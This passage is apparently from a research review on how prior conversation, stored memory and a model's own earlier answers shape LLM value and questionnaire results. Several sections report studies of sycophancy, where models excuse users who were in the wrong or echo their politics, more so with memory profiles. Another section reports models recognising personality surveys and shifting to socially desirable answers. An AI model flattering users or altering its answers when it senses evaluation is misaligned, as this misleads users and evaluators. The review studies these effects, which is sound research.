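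Multiple choice doesn't always make models more consistent. In tests by Moore and colleagues, Yi was 27% more consistent within a topic when it chose from options than when it wrote freely, but Llama 2 was 20% less consistent. *GYROval* (2026) reviews other conflicting results. In one study, models' survey answers looked almost random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural leanings were stronger when models could answer freely.

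Results for newer models are also mixed. *AuAu* compares models' scores with the response options in the usual and reverse order, and reports correlations of 0.93 for fixed options and 0.73 for open answers. But these are correlations across models, so they would stay high even if reversing the order shifted every model's score by the same amount. Researchers also disagree about whether models are more sensitive than people to the order and wording of questions. Röttger and colleagues consider models far more unstable, while *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats the question as unsettled because order and wording affect human moral judgments too.

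Format can explain some of Lee and colleagues' results more easily than others. A general habit of agreeing, or of picking later-lettered options, would make answers to all items more uniform, but it would not by itself make a model steadier on fairness than on purity. Format could produce that difference only if its effect depended on what the item is about.

Some of the consistency in models' questionnaire answers seems to depend on items whose topic is obvious, though the evidence is stronger for personality than for values. Song and colleagues rewrote questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious, so that "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. They then measured how much of the variation in ratings depended on which trait or value an item belonged to. Across eight open models, this share fell from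 49% to 24% on a personality questionnaire. On the Portrait Values Questionnaire it fell from 53% to 43%, and the drop was not statistically significant.

### Isolation as a matter of degree

A single-turn test can be useful even if a fresh prompt doesn't remove every outside influence. Lee and colleagues removed earlier replies, stored memory and opponents, and the answers were still concentrated, so none of these can explain the concentration. An experiment with long conversations would have struggled to establish this.

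The remaining possible explanations are also easier to check in fresh prompts, where one answer cannot affect the next. A tester can reword the question, reverse the options or ask for free text, and see whether the result holds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that further training on opinions amplified certain values in three models, and repeated the measurement with four other prompt templates. The size of the effect depended somewhat on the template, but the amplification was still visible under several of them. An effect that persists across such changes is more likely to be a property of the model.

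Ruling out earlier replies and memory as causes of a stable answer does not identify the actual cause, which may be a trained preference, the answer format or a failure to adopt the persona. The result also does not show that earlier replies and memory have no effect in conversation, where they may reinforce a trained preference. Step 3 is defensible if the fresh prompts vary in wording and format as well as persona, and if the conclusion is limited to prompts of that kind.

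### Explaining a result and predicting behaviour

Researchers may want to know why a model gives an answer, or they may want to know what it will tell its users. For the first purpose, earlier conversation is a confound, a second possible cause that they need to remove or hold constant. For the second, it is part of what they are trying to measure. The probability that users receive answer y to question x is

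Σ w(c) × p(y | x, c)

where w(c) is the share of occasions on which the question follows conversation c. A single-turn test measures only the case in which c is empty.

In the invented example of the noisy neighbour, the average rating was 4.00 when the tester asked the question in a new chat and 3.05 when the tester asked it after the conversation. If a fifth of users asked in a new chat and the rest asked after a conversation like that one, the average rating in use would be 0.2 × 4.00 + 0.8 × 3.05 = 3.24. The single-turn average would still be accurate for new chats, but it would be about three quarters of a point higher than the average in use. If nearly all users asked in a new chat, the single-turn average would predict the average in use well.

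*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) shows that a model's answers can be stable across fresh conversations but still change within one. The models played patients and filled in a questionnaire about symptoms. For five of six models, scores typically varied by only 2–4% between separate conversations, and in 30% of combinations of item and condition, all 50 runs gave the same score. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire during nine exchanges of otherwise neutral dialogue, scores rose in four of the five models they tested this way (Claude, DeepSeek, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and fell slightly in GPT-OSS. The questionnaire measured the symptoms of a role, not the model's values, but the experiment shows that repeatable answers aren't enough to predict how a model will behave later in a chat. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns more generally that the conditions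 that give the most reliable measurements may be the least like ordinary use.

Some tendencies, such as how readily a model revises a verdict, cannot appear in response to a prompt with no earlier conversation. *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation* describes discussions in which models assigned blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas. GPT-4.1 revised its verdicts 0.6–3.1% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 28–41% of the time. For a similar reason, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes two prompts that contain an earlier exchange written in advance, to test whether a model adjusts to the user.

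Adding turns does not necessarily make a test realistic. *CAPE* (2025) proposes keeping earlier questions and answers in the context during a personality test, arguing that this is closer to real use. But that history consists of more questionnaire items, which few users would send. Song and colleagues used only single messages and still found a large gap between the values a model reports in questionnaires and those in its replies to everyday requests. Two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire ranked a model's ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the longer version and the values in the replies was only 0.31. The kind of question can therefore matter as much as the number of turns.

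Röttger and colleagues recommend designing tests to resemble a particular use and limiting claims to that use. A company could follow this advice by recording the model's answers in a sample of real conversations, without finding out what causes them. Its forecasts of the model's answers would hold as long as the conversations stayed similar. But if it added stored memory or rewrote its system message, it would need to know which parts of the context had shaped those answers.

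## Earlier conversation and stored memory

A conversation can change a model's answers even when nobody in it argues for anything. The context for a question can include a chat about chess, the first half of a questionnaire or a note saved last month. Such text may lead the model to give a topic more weight than it would in a fresh prompt. It may also reveal the user's views, which the model may then echo. A long stretch of text may weaken the effect of an earlier instruction.

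### Unrelated talk

Early evidence comes from Kovač and colleagues, who tested 21 models from 2023 and early 2024. They had each model chat with a second copy of itself, which they told to play a human user who writes one sentence at a time. The opening message, which set the topic, was a request for a joke, an invitation to write a poem together, a question about the Battle of Hastings, a sentence with grammar mistakes, or the chess move "1. e4". After three more messages, they made 40 copies of the chat and ended each with a different item from the older, 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, so that no answer could affect another. This design is called a forked conversation in this report.

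In some runs the model also played a character, either one of 60 from Tolkien's novels or one of 50 famous real people. The researchers calculated two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability measures whether differences between characters persist across conversation topics. It is high if Gandalf puts more weight on tradition than Gollum does, whether the chat was about chess or poetry. The researchers ranked the characters by their score on one value after each chat, correlated the rankings for each pair of topics, and averaged the results over all pairs and all ten values. Ipsative stability measures whether a single respondent's priorities stay in the same order. It is high if Gandalf ranks kindness above tradition after both chats. Both measures are 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

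Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was the most stable model with characters. Its rank-order stability was 0.43 for Tolkien's characters and 0.50 for the real people, compared with 0.24 and 0.46 for Qwen-72B. The better of two GPT-3.5 versions scored 0.20 on Tolkien's characters, and the Llama 2 and Phi models generally did worse. Without a character, Mixtral had an ipsative stability of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for Qwen-72B and 0.47 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B.

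For comparison, Kovač and colleagues cite two long-term studies of people, which found rank-order stability of 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. No model playing characters came close to 0.66, even though a change of chat topic is a much smaller disturbance than eight years of early adulthood.

These results compare one chat with another rather than with a question asked in a fresh conversation, so they don't show in which direction a chat moves a model's values. The chats in each comparison also differ in both topic and wording. We can't tell how much of the instability is due to the topic without knowing how stable the answers are between two chats on the same topic, such as chess.

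The chats affected choices as well as ratings. When characters decided how many of ten coins to give a beggar, the highest rank-order stability was 0.31. When they found a bag and could keep it, hand it to a bartender or return it to its owner, no model scored above 0.16. The only fairly stable choice was how much time personas of real people set aside for religious practice, at up to 0.68. Perhaps this is because the answer follows directly from who the person is (the 50 people included the Dalai Lama).

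A story about right and wrong is a less neutral background than a chess game. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) gave eight models an account of someone's past good or bad deeds before a new moral choice. Gemma 2 9B was the most affected: its probability of choosing the moral action shifted by 15.4 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant in five models and practically absent in OLMo 1B. Attributing the deeds to a different person reduced the effect in four models, so part of it seems to come from keeping a character consistent. But someone else's deeds still shifted the choice in three models, which suggests that the story's topic can influence the choice by itself.

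Research on newer models has mostly measured agreement with the user rather than scores on a value questionnaire. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked models for advice on personal conflicts in which the user had behaved badly. In one condition, they first inserted a long series of randomly chosen chats about factual questions and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the user. The share of replies that found no fault with the user rose by 5 percentage points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout.

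Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a small effect in the opposite direction. They placed about 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and programming before the question and tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. On average, the models became 1.45 percentage points less likely to agree with a claim they should have challenged.

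The two experiments used different questions and mostly different models, but the filler text may also explain part of the disagreement. Solved mathematics problems are examples of correcting mistakes, while writing help is usually an example of giving people what they ask for. If so, unrelated text isn't a neutral control, and a tester should try more than one kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the same 89 messages throughout. Jain and colleagues varied theirs, but had to discard 55% of the unrelated contexts for Llama 4 Scout because the model produced gibberish after them. Its rise of 15 points therefore applies only to the contexts it could handle.

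### Earlier questionnaire items

Earlier items in a questionnaire can also be context for later ones. If a model has just rated an item on obeying rules, both the item and the rating may influence its answer to the next item, on respecting tradition. Survey researchers call this a carry-over effect.

Rozen and colleagues put all 57 items into one prompt, so a model's earlier answers could easily have influenced its later ones. When they added a phrase naming a priority, the models' answers formed a human-like circle of values. The phrase alone could have produced this pattern, even if the models did not keep their later answers consistent with their earlier ones. A model that judged each item by its distance from the named priority would have produced the circle even if the researchers had asked each item in a fresh prompt with the same phrase. A shared context is also not enough to make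 answers coherent, since GPT-4's answers fitted the circle poorly without such a phrase.

In an appendix, Rozen and colleagues compare giving the model all the items at once with having it answer them one at a time. They ran this comparison only on two Llama 3.1 models because the second method is more expensive with commercial models. The table gives the distance from the human plot (0 is a perfect match) at the setting that minimises random variation.

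| Added to the instructions | 8B, all at once | 8B, one by one | 70B, all at once | 70B, one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named priority | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| A short description written by the model | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| A title and surname | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Neither method is consistently closer to the human pattern. The rankings of the 19 values were also similar overall, although they differed significantly in one comparison, for the 70B model with only the basic instructions (p = 0.004). Three of the four one-by-one figures for each model are identical at a second, more random setting. That would be a strange coincidence in separate runs and could be a copying error, so the results warrant some caution.

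Even if the figures are right, they provide little evidence about carry-over. The model can read the last item before rating the first only when it receives all the items at once. But in both conditions its earlier ratings are part of the text it continues, assuming the one-by-one version kept them in the transcript. The comparison therefore tests whether being able to read ahead matters. To measure carry-over, the researchers would have needed a third condition with each item in a fresh prompt.

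A personality questionnaire provides more direct evidence. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3, PaLM 2 and other models on the Big Five, which are broad traits such as extraversion and neuroticism. All the models' answers leaned toward the socially desirable end of each trait. The study compared scores when ten questions appeared together with scores when each appeared alone, and found the largest bias in the larger and more recent models. When shown as few as five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell over 90% of the time that the questions came from a personality survey. The bias was similar when the questions were paraphrased, so the models were not simply repeating memorised answers.

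Earlier items in a personality test seem to matter because they make the test's purpose obvious. One question about being talkative is hard to identify as part of a personality test, but ten such questions are recognisable as one, and the model may then shift to answers that make a good impression. The same could happen with a values questionnaire, where care and fairness are the obvious good answers. But a single values item, such as whether it is wrong to hurt a defenceless animal, already makes its topic plain, so more items might add less than in a personality test. There is too little evidence on carry-over between value items to settle this.

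### How stored memory reaches an answer

Many chat products also carry information from one conversation to the next, a feature called persistent memory. The details differ between products, and companies reveal little about them, but a typical system works roughly as follows.

During or after a conversation, a program looks for facts that may be useful later. This program is often a language model instructed to summarise what it learns about the user. It may write "is training to be a nurse", "has fallen out with her sister" and "dislikes being contradicted". It saves these notes in a file or database linked to the user's account.

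When the user starts a new chat, the software selects which notes to use. If there are few, it can include them all as a short profile. If there are many, it can search for those that resemble the new message, so that a question about a family wedding brings up the note about the sister. It places these notes in the context before the user's question, often in the system message, where the user doesn't see them.

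Suppose two people each open a new chat and ask whether they were wrong to miss a sister's wedding because of a work trip. One account has a note that the user is close to her family and feels guilty about working too much. The other has a note that the user is building a company and believes ambition requires sacrifice. In the notation used for fresh and mid-conversation questions, the first answer is drawn from p(y | x, m₁) and the second from p(y | x, m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the two sets of notes. The model and the question x are the same. The model may tell one user that she should apologise and the other that he made a reasonable choice, and neither can see why the replies differ.

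Even in a new chat, a researcher who tests a chat product from an ordinary account may therefore be testing it together with months of notes stored from her earlier conversations. Jain and colleagues point out that companies' programming interfaces don't offer the memory features of their chat products. Tests through these interfaces avoid the problem, but they also can't show what the memory does, so outside researchers who want to study it have to build their own version.

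The stored material can include more than what users have told the model. Jain and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's web search history and that Meta's AI app uses data from Facebook and Instagram.

Errors can also arise when a memory system saves its notes, before the model reads them. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) includes conversations in which a simulated user states a mistaken moral view about how to act in some situation, then accepts the assistant's correction and repeats the better view. A memory system that kept only the first message would record the user as holding a view she had given up.

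### Memory and agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's excessive agreement with its users or flattery of them. Memory creates more opportunities for it, since the model can echo opinions that the user hasn't mentioned in the current chat. *PersistBench* (2026) tests this by combining objective questions with memories of false or extreme beliefs. The memories may also describe the user as an expert on the subject, or include an identity that the model could flatter. *OP-Bench* (2026) has a separate category for values, with questions that contain exaggerated value claims written to fit the user's profile and encourage the model to agree.

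For two weeks, Jain and colleagues had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions. Each student had one continuous conversation, sending 90 messages on average, and a typical conversation reached about 34,000 tokens. To build a memory profile of each student, the researchers then had a model read the conversation in chunks of 5,000 tokens and update its notes after each chunk.

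For moral judgment, the researchers used ten stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all ten. The researchers rewrote the stories so that any student might have sent them, and ended each with a question such as "Was I wrong?". A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and agreed with the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

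The table shows how often this happened without context and how many percentage points the rate changed with the student's own conversation or memory profile.

| Model (2025) | No context | Own conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
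| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a page of notes raised the rate from 30% to roughly 75%. The changes come from a regression that also includes the student's gender, politics, and how well the model understood the student's personality. Each figure therefore strictly describes students who were neither men nor liberals and whose personalities the model did not understand at all. But none of these other factors had a significant effect, so the average change was probably similar.

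Surprisingly, a summary of the conversation had much more effect than the conversation itself in three of the models. This may be because the summary came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the full conversation did not. Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. Testing a different student's profile with the same instruction would have helped to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the information.

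The experiment also can't show whether the context made the model side with the user or made it more lenient with everybody, because the person asking was in the wrong in every story. If the sister in the wedding example asked about the same conflict, a lenient model would reassure her too, while a model that sided with its user would tell her that her brother had let her down.

To test political answers, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including abortion, immigration and taxes. The students rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation was to their own views, without knowing which ones the model had generated with their conversation in its context. This test did not include memory profiles. Including the conversation did not significantly change the average rating (+0.18 for Claude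 and −0.04 for GPT).

The models' explanations were closer to a student's views when the model guessed the student's politics more accurately. The researchers had each model guess the student's political views, and the students rated the guess from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each additional point went with a shift toward the student's views of 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT on the four-point scale. Compared with no guess, a very accurate guess went with a shift of about 0.4 for Claude and 0.2 for GPT. The same students rated both the guesses and the explanations, so some of this link may come from students who liked everything the model wrote.

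Students also gave different ratings to the two explanations in 48% of the pairs. The conversation may not have caused these differences, because a model can easily suggest a carbon tax in one reply and solar subsidies in the next, even when both are replies to fresh prompts, and a student may like one more than the other. The researchers did not ask for ratings of two fresh explanations, which would have shown how often this happens by chance.

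These two experiments measured whether a model excuses its user and whether its explanations suit the user's politics, not how it scores on a values questionnaire. A model might do both and still rate fairness at 6 in every user's account. It might also do neither, but rate tradition higher when its memory includes a note that the user is deeply religious. Testing this would require giving the same model the same questionnaire with different stored profiles, and such evidence is scarce.

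### Topic, user and length

The experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues goes furthest in separating the effects of topic, user and length, although it again measures agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented users, each with a one-paragraph profile and a long chat history. Each message tempts the model to accept a claim about facts, morality, the user's self-image, the user's own work or the nature of AI. The researchers used a language model as judge to count how often a model agreed with a claim that it should have corrected or qualified. The judge matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of a set of 299 replies.

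Each model received the same messages under 13 conditions. The chats and the technical text were about 32,000 tokens long. Some of the average changes are listed below.

| Text before the message | Change in unwarranted agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +7.0 |
| A very different person's profile | +0.3 |
| Technical text | −1.5 |
| The user's own chats | +1.7 |
| A very different person's chats | +2.2 |
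| The user's own profile, then technical text | +2.4 |
| The user's own profile, then the user's own chats | +3.5 |

The first two rows show the effect of knowing the user. Both conditions add a paragraph about a person, but only a paragraph about the person asking makes a clear difference. This control, which was missing from the work with students, suggests that the content of a profile matters, not just its presence. All 14 models agreed more when they had the user's own profile, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

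The increase was 11.6 points for claims about AI, 5.2 for factual claims and 6.0 for claims about the user's self-image. Since the five kinds of claim are about equally common, the average for the other two, moral claims and claims about the user's work, must be roughly 6 points. Moral claims therefore don't seem well protected from the effect, but this estimate combines them with claims about the user's work.

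The chats seem to work differently from the profiles. A stranger's chats increased agreement slightly more than the user's own, although the researchers had chosen the stranger to differ in age, gender, job, politics and ethnicity. If the models had been repeating views they found in the chats, the stranger's chats should have had a smaller effect. Replacing 90% of the personal chats with technical text did not weaken the effect either. Personal conversation in general appears to be enough to increase agreement, perhaps because of its friendly tone or the example set by the assistant's replies. At equal length, a stranger's chats led to 3.7 points more agreement than technical text, which is a fair estimate of the effect of the kind of conversation without any information about the user.

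Length alone had no such effect, at least with this technical text, but it weakened the effect of the profile. The user's own profile added 7.0 points when it came directly before the message, but only 3.9 points when the technical text came between them (the difference between +2.4 and −1.5). After the user's own chats, the profile added even less (1.8 points), probably in part because the chats had already revealed much of what was in it.

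Kovač and colleagues found a similar decline for personas. They had Mixtral play Tolkien's characters and lengthened the chats from 3 messages to 43. Rank-order stability, which measures whether the characters keep their differences from each other, fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, with most of the drop in the first 35 messages. Ipsative stability, which measures whether each character keeps its own priorities in the same order, stayed high throughout.

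An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose that after a short chat, Gandalf scores 5.5 on kindness, Bilbo 4.5 and Sauron 1.5. If a change of topic moves each score by up to half a point, the order stays the same. Suppose instead that after a long chat all three score between 4.5 and 4.8. The same half-point changes can then put them in any order, so rank-order stability collapses. But if all three also score about 2 on power, each still ranks kindness well above power, so ipsative stability remains high. Kovač and colleagues confirmed that this happened with Mixtral, whose characters drifted toward a similar set of values as the chats grew longer.

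Lee and colleagues measured value inertia by how little a model's answers vary when its persona changes. If they had added a long chat between the persona and the question, and the personas had faded as they did in Mixtral, their Inertia Index would probably have risen. The model's values would have seemed firmer only because it had stopped following the persona. Lee and colleagues were therefore right to worry that conversation itself could make answers more stable.

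It is less certain that length caused the drift. In a further test of Mixtral and Mistral 7B with 14 topics, rank-order stability was lower after chats with longer opening messages, which fits that explanation. But in the main experiment, longer chats also contained more of Mixtral's replies, which may have made the characters sound more like Mixtral usually does.

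## The effect of a model's own earlier answers

A model's own replies, which may have helped to blur Mixtral's characters, can also keep its later answers the same. Lee and colleagues call this self-consistency, meaning that a reply agrees with the model's own earlier replies. (A method that samples many answers and takes the majority has the same name but is something else.)

### Why models repeat or revise their answers

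A language model learns to predict how a text continues, and people who write several messages mostly agree with themselves. Suppose a model has learned from a forum where half the members want to ban fireworks and half do not, and where each member states their usual view 97.5% of the time. Asked fresh, an accurate predictor should say yes half the time, because nothing shows which kind of member is writing. If the writer has already said yes, the probability that the same writer says yes again is

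0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.95

The model's first answer was a matter of chance, but it is good evidence of what the second will be. Later training on conversations probably strengthens this tendency to answer consistently, since people who rate replies are unlikely to prefer an assistant that contradicts itself.

Training can also make a model more likely to change its earlier answer. Developers reward models for improving their answers, and users often return to an answer because they want a better one, so a model that sees its own answer again may revise it as if it were a draft. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) suggest this as one reason some models reverse their decisions, although they did not test it. They also suggest that models trained to reason step by step may start the problem over.

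### A firm model with no leaning

A hypothetical model has no leaning on the fireworks ban. The first time someone asks in a conversation, it picks yes or no at random. Whenever the question comes up again, it repeats its previous answer 95% of the time. A second hypothetical model ignores its earlier answers and says yes 97.4% of the time.

| | Random start, then repetition | Steady leaning |
|---|---|---|
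| Two successive answers in a conversation agree | 95% | 95% |
| Answers in two fresh conversations agree | 50% | 95% |
| First and eleventh answers in a conversation agree | 67% | 95% |
| Overall share of "yes" | 50% | 97% |

Asking twice in one conversation doesn't distinguish these models, but asking in separate conversations does. The first model appears consistent within a conversation but has no value inertia. With two options instead of six, the Inertia Index of Lee and colleagues would be 0 for its answers in new conversations and about 0.83 for the second model's.

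The 67% arises because repeating an answer 95% of the time is equivalent to copying it 90% of the time and tossing a new coin otherwise. After k further questions, the probability that the model has only copied is 0.9ᵏ, so the first and last answers agree with probability

0.9ᵏ + ½ (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

This falls toward 50% as k grows, so a long conversation could expose this model, but not a model that always copies its first answer.

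Averaged over many conversations, half of the first model's answers are yes, the same share as in fresh prompts. A single-turn test would predict this average correctly but miss that about half of users repeatedly get yes, while the rest repeatedly get no.

A model with a clear leaning can also seem inconsistent in dialogue. Suppose a model says yes in 90% of fresh conversations, but reverses its answer half the time when asked again with that answer in context. Its successive answers within a conversation would agree only 50% of the time, while its answers in two fresh conversations would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

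### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, ran a similar comparison on real models, using factual questions rather than questions about values. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city, and recorded its answer and the probability it gave each option. They then asked again, either leaving the first answer in the transcript or replacing it with "xx". The second message also included advice from a fictitious second model. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was replaced with "xx", and its stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%.

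Across 2,000 questions, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. In the cleaner comparison, without advice, Gemma changed its answer about 12% of the time when the first was hidden, a figure calculated from the published averages, and never when it was visible. This effect is smaller than in the thought experiment but goes in the same direction.

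Seeing its earlier answer affected Gemma most where it had been least sure. Without advice, Gemma changed hidden answers steadily more often as its initial confidence fell, but it never changed visible ones, whatever its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues asked no questions about values, but if values behave the same way, a conversation would add little stability on harm and fairness, where answers in fresh conversations are already consistent, and much more on loyalty, authority and purity. All five concerns might then look equally firm in a long chat, which would hide the main pattern that Lee and colleagues found.

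They also tested three explanations for the effect. One was that Gemma was just copying its earlier answer, in which case it should also copy a wrong one. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer, so it was still processing the question.

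The effect may also occur because text in the context has more influence than knowledge stored in the weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the first answer and the facts were in the context. The effect persisted: the model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when its first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

Finally, they told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden. The effect apparently depended on whether the context presented the answer as Gemma's own.

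Gemma was also too easily swayed by disagreement. With its answer hidden, it switched in 85.0% of cases after contrary advice, and even with its answer visible it did so in 39.2%. To judge whether this was excessive, the researchers calculated how far Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, would lower the model's confidence. Suppose it is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

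(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

When the answer was hidden, Gemma's changes after contrary advice were on average 2.58 times as large as the rule prescribes. In this example, a change of that size would lower its confidence to about 0.37, so it would favour the other option. Supporting advice had roughly the correct effect.

At worst, the advice had a stated accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance on a question with two options. When such advice contradicted a first answer that Gemma could not see, Gemma still switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. The same model can therefore resist changing its answer when it reads that answer, but change it readily when it reads someone else's. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep answers they could see.

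### Putting a decision back into the context

Lee and Park studied decisions with no correct answer, some of which involve values. They wrote eight Korean-language scenarios from student life, including ethical conflicts and the allocation of scarce resources. The model had to list the facts, assumptions and emotional signals it was relying on, and then choose an action. The researchers put this output back into the context for a second turn and asked for a decision again. Their decision flip rate is

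pairs in which the first and second actions differ / all matched pairs

The rate at which models departed from their first decision ranged from 0.01 to 0.85 across 19 models from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 0.82, even though its answers to repeated fresh prompts were very similar in meaning (0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical). However, that similarity score compares whole replies, and two replies can share most of their reasoning but recommend different actions.

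A flip rate also needs a baseline, because two decisions can differ by chance. For 12 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Lee and Park report an average flip rate of 0.385 when the models could not see their own earlier decisions and 0.069 when they could. The rate fell in all 12 models, and six never changed a decision after seeing the earlier one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still had a rate of 0.644.

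Part of this improvement may come from the required format. The same 12 models had a flip rate of only 0.080 when they answered freely, without listing facts, assumptions and emotions. The format may therefore have made decisions less stable, and reinserting the earlier output may have done little more than reverse that effect. The study labels the 0.080 as a result with the earlier output carried over but also describes it as single-turn, so the right comparison is unclear.

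The choice of headings also affected the rate, which was 0.419 when the models had to fill in time, place, participant, activity and object, but 0.082 with colour, animal, weather, food and mood. These differences suggest that a model's response to its earlier output depends heavily on what that output looks like, although Lee and Park treat the response as a property of the model. One of the researchers has also applied for patents on parts of the method, including the separation of facts, assumptions and emotions. The wide range among the older models still shows that self-consistency is not a constant that a tester could subtract from every model's results.

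### Early answers in longer tasks

The most extensive evidence that early replies shape later ones comes from tasks such as programming and arithmetic, which have little to do with values. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split the instructions for six kinds of task into pieces. In one problem, a user first asks how much profit a friend made on his house, and only later mentions the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

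The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. The average score was about 90% when the full instructions came at once and 65% when they came in pieces, although a model could make an attempt at every turn and got credit for its best one. (The abstract gives the average drop as 39%, which is larger than these two averages imply.)

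Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and split the decline into two parts. A model's aptitude, its score in the best tenth of runs, fell by 15%, while its unreliability, the gap between its best and worst tenths, rose by 112%. The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a solution too early and then relied on it too much. These guesses resemble the random first answer in the thought experiment, because runs that begin with different guesses will produce very different results if the guesses persist. But the models also had to combine information from several messages, which could cause errors even if they never relied on an earlier answer.

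*Breaking Contextual Inertia* examines more directly how much the models rely on their earlier replies. Its conversations include some in which the user adds information and others in which the user corrects a mistake in the original problem. GPT-4o rated how closely the reasoning in each final answer followed that of the previous reply. The resemblance was usually strong, and about equally so whether the final answer was right or wrong. The models thus seemed to keep their earlier reasoning whether or not it was sound.

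GPT-4o also sorted wrong final answers by cause, using only problems that the tested model could usually solve when it got all the information at once. It traced 70–90% of these errors to earlier replies that were wrong or that were misleading in light of what the user said later. But GPT-4o judged this from transcripts, without an experiment that removed the earlier replies. A final answer may resemble the previous one only because the same model is solving nearly the same problem. Kumaran and colleagues could rule out that explanation by hiding the first answer.

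We also can't infer from these results whether a model would defend an early moral judgment in the same way. A user who corrects a number has shown that the earlier calculation is wrong, but when a user adds details about a quarrel, the same verdict may still be reasonable. Arguments between models are closer to the quarrel example, and some models tend to repeat their verdicts from round to round in those arguments.

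### Attitudes after writing an essay

People who agree to write an essay against their own opinion often move toward the position they defended. The shift is usually larger if they believe they chose to write it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o shifts in the same way. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution as a control. It then answered four questions rating Putin's leadership and impact on Russia. The instructions called these questions an unrelated task and told the model to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

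In a first experiment with 150 essays, ratings were much higher after a favourable essay than after the control (d = 2.16) and much lower after a critical one (d = 1.80). Telling the model to disregard its earlier text was not enough to restore the answers it would have given without the essay.

In a second experiment with 900 essays, the researchers either ordered GPT-4o to write a particular kind of essay or said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. The gap between ratings after favourable and critical essays was 1.76 standard deviations when they gave an order and 2.32 when they offered a choice. Differences in essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not explain the larger gap. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has an analogue of a human self, because the essays affected the ratings more when it had ostensibly chosen what to write.

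However, about three quarters of the gap appeared even when the model had no choice, and people typically change little in that condition. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may be a simple effect of context, with favourable text making further favourable text more likely. They base their case on the additional effect of choice, which they would not expect from context alone.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that everything that happens in a conversation with a model works through the context, so the context is not a rival explanation. An offer of choice is also text in the context, and small changes in a prompt can have large and surprising effects. They also found that the tone of an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it, which suggests that the model was responding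 to the essay's content rather than to having written it.

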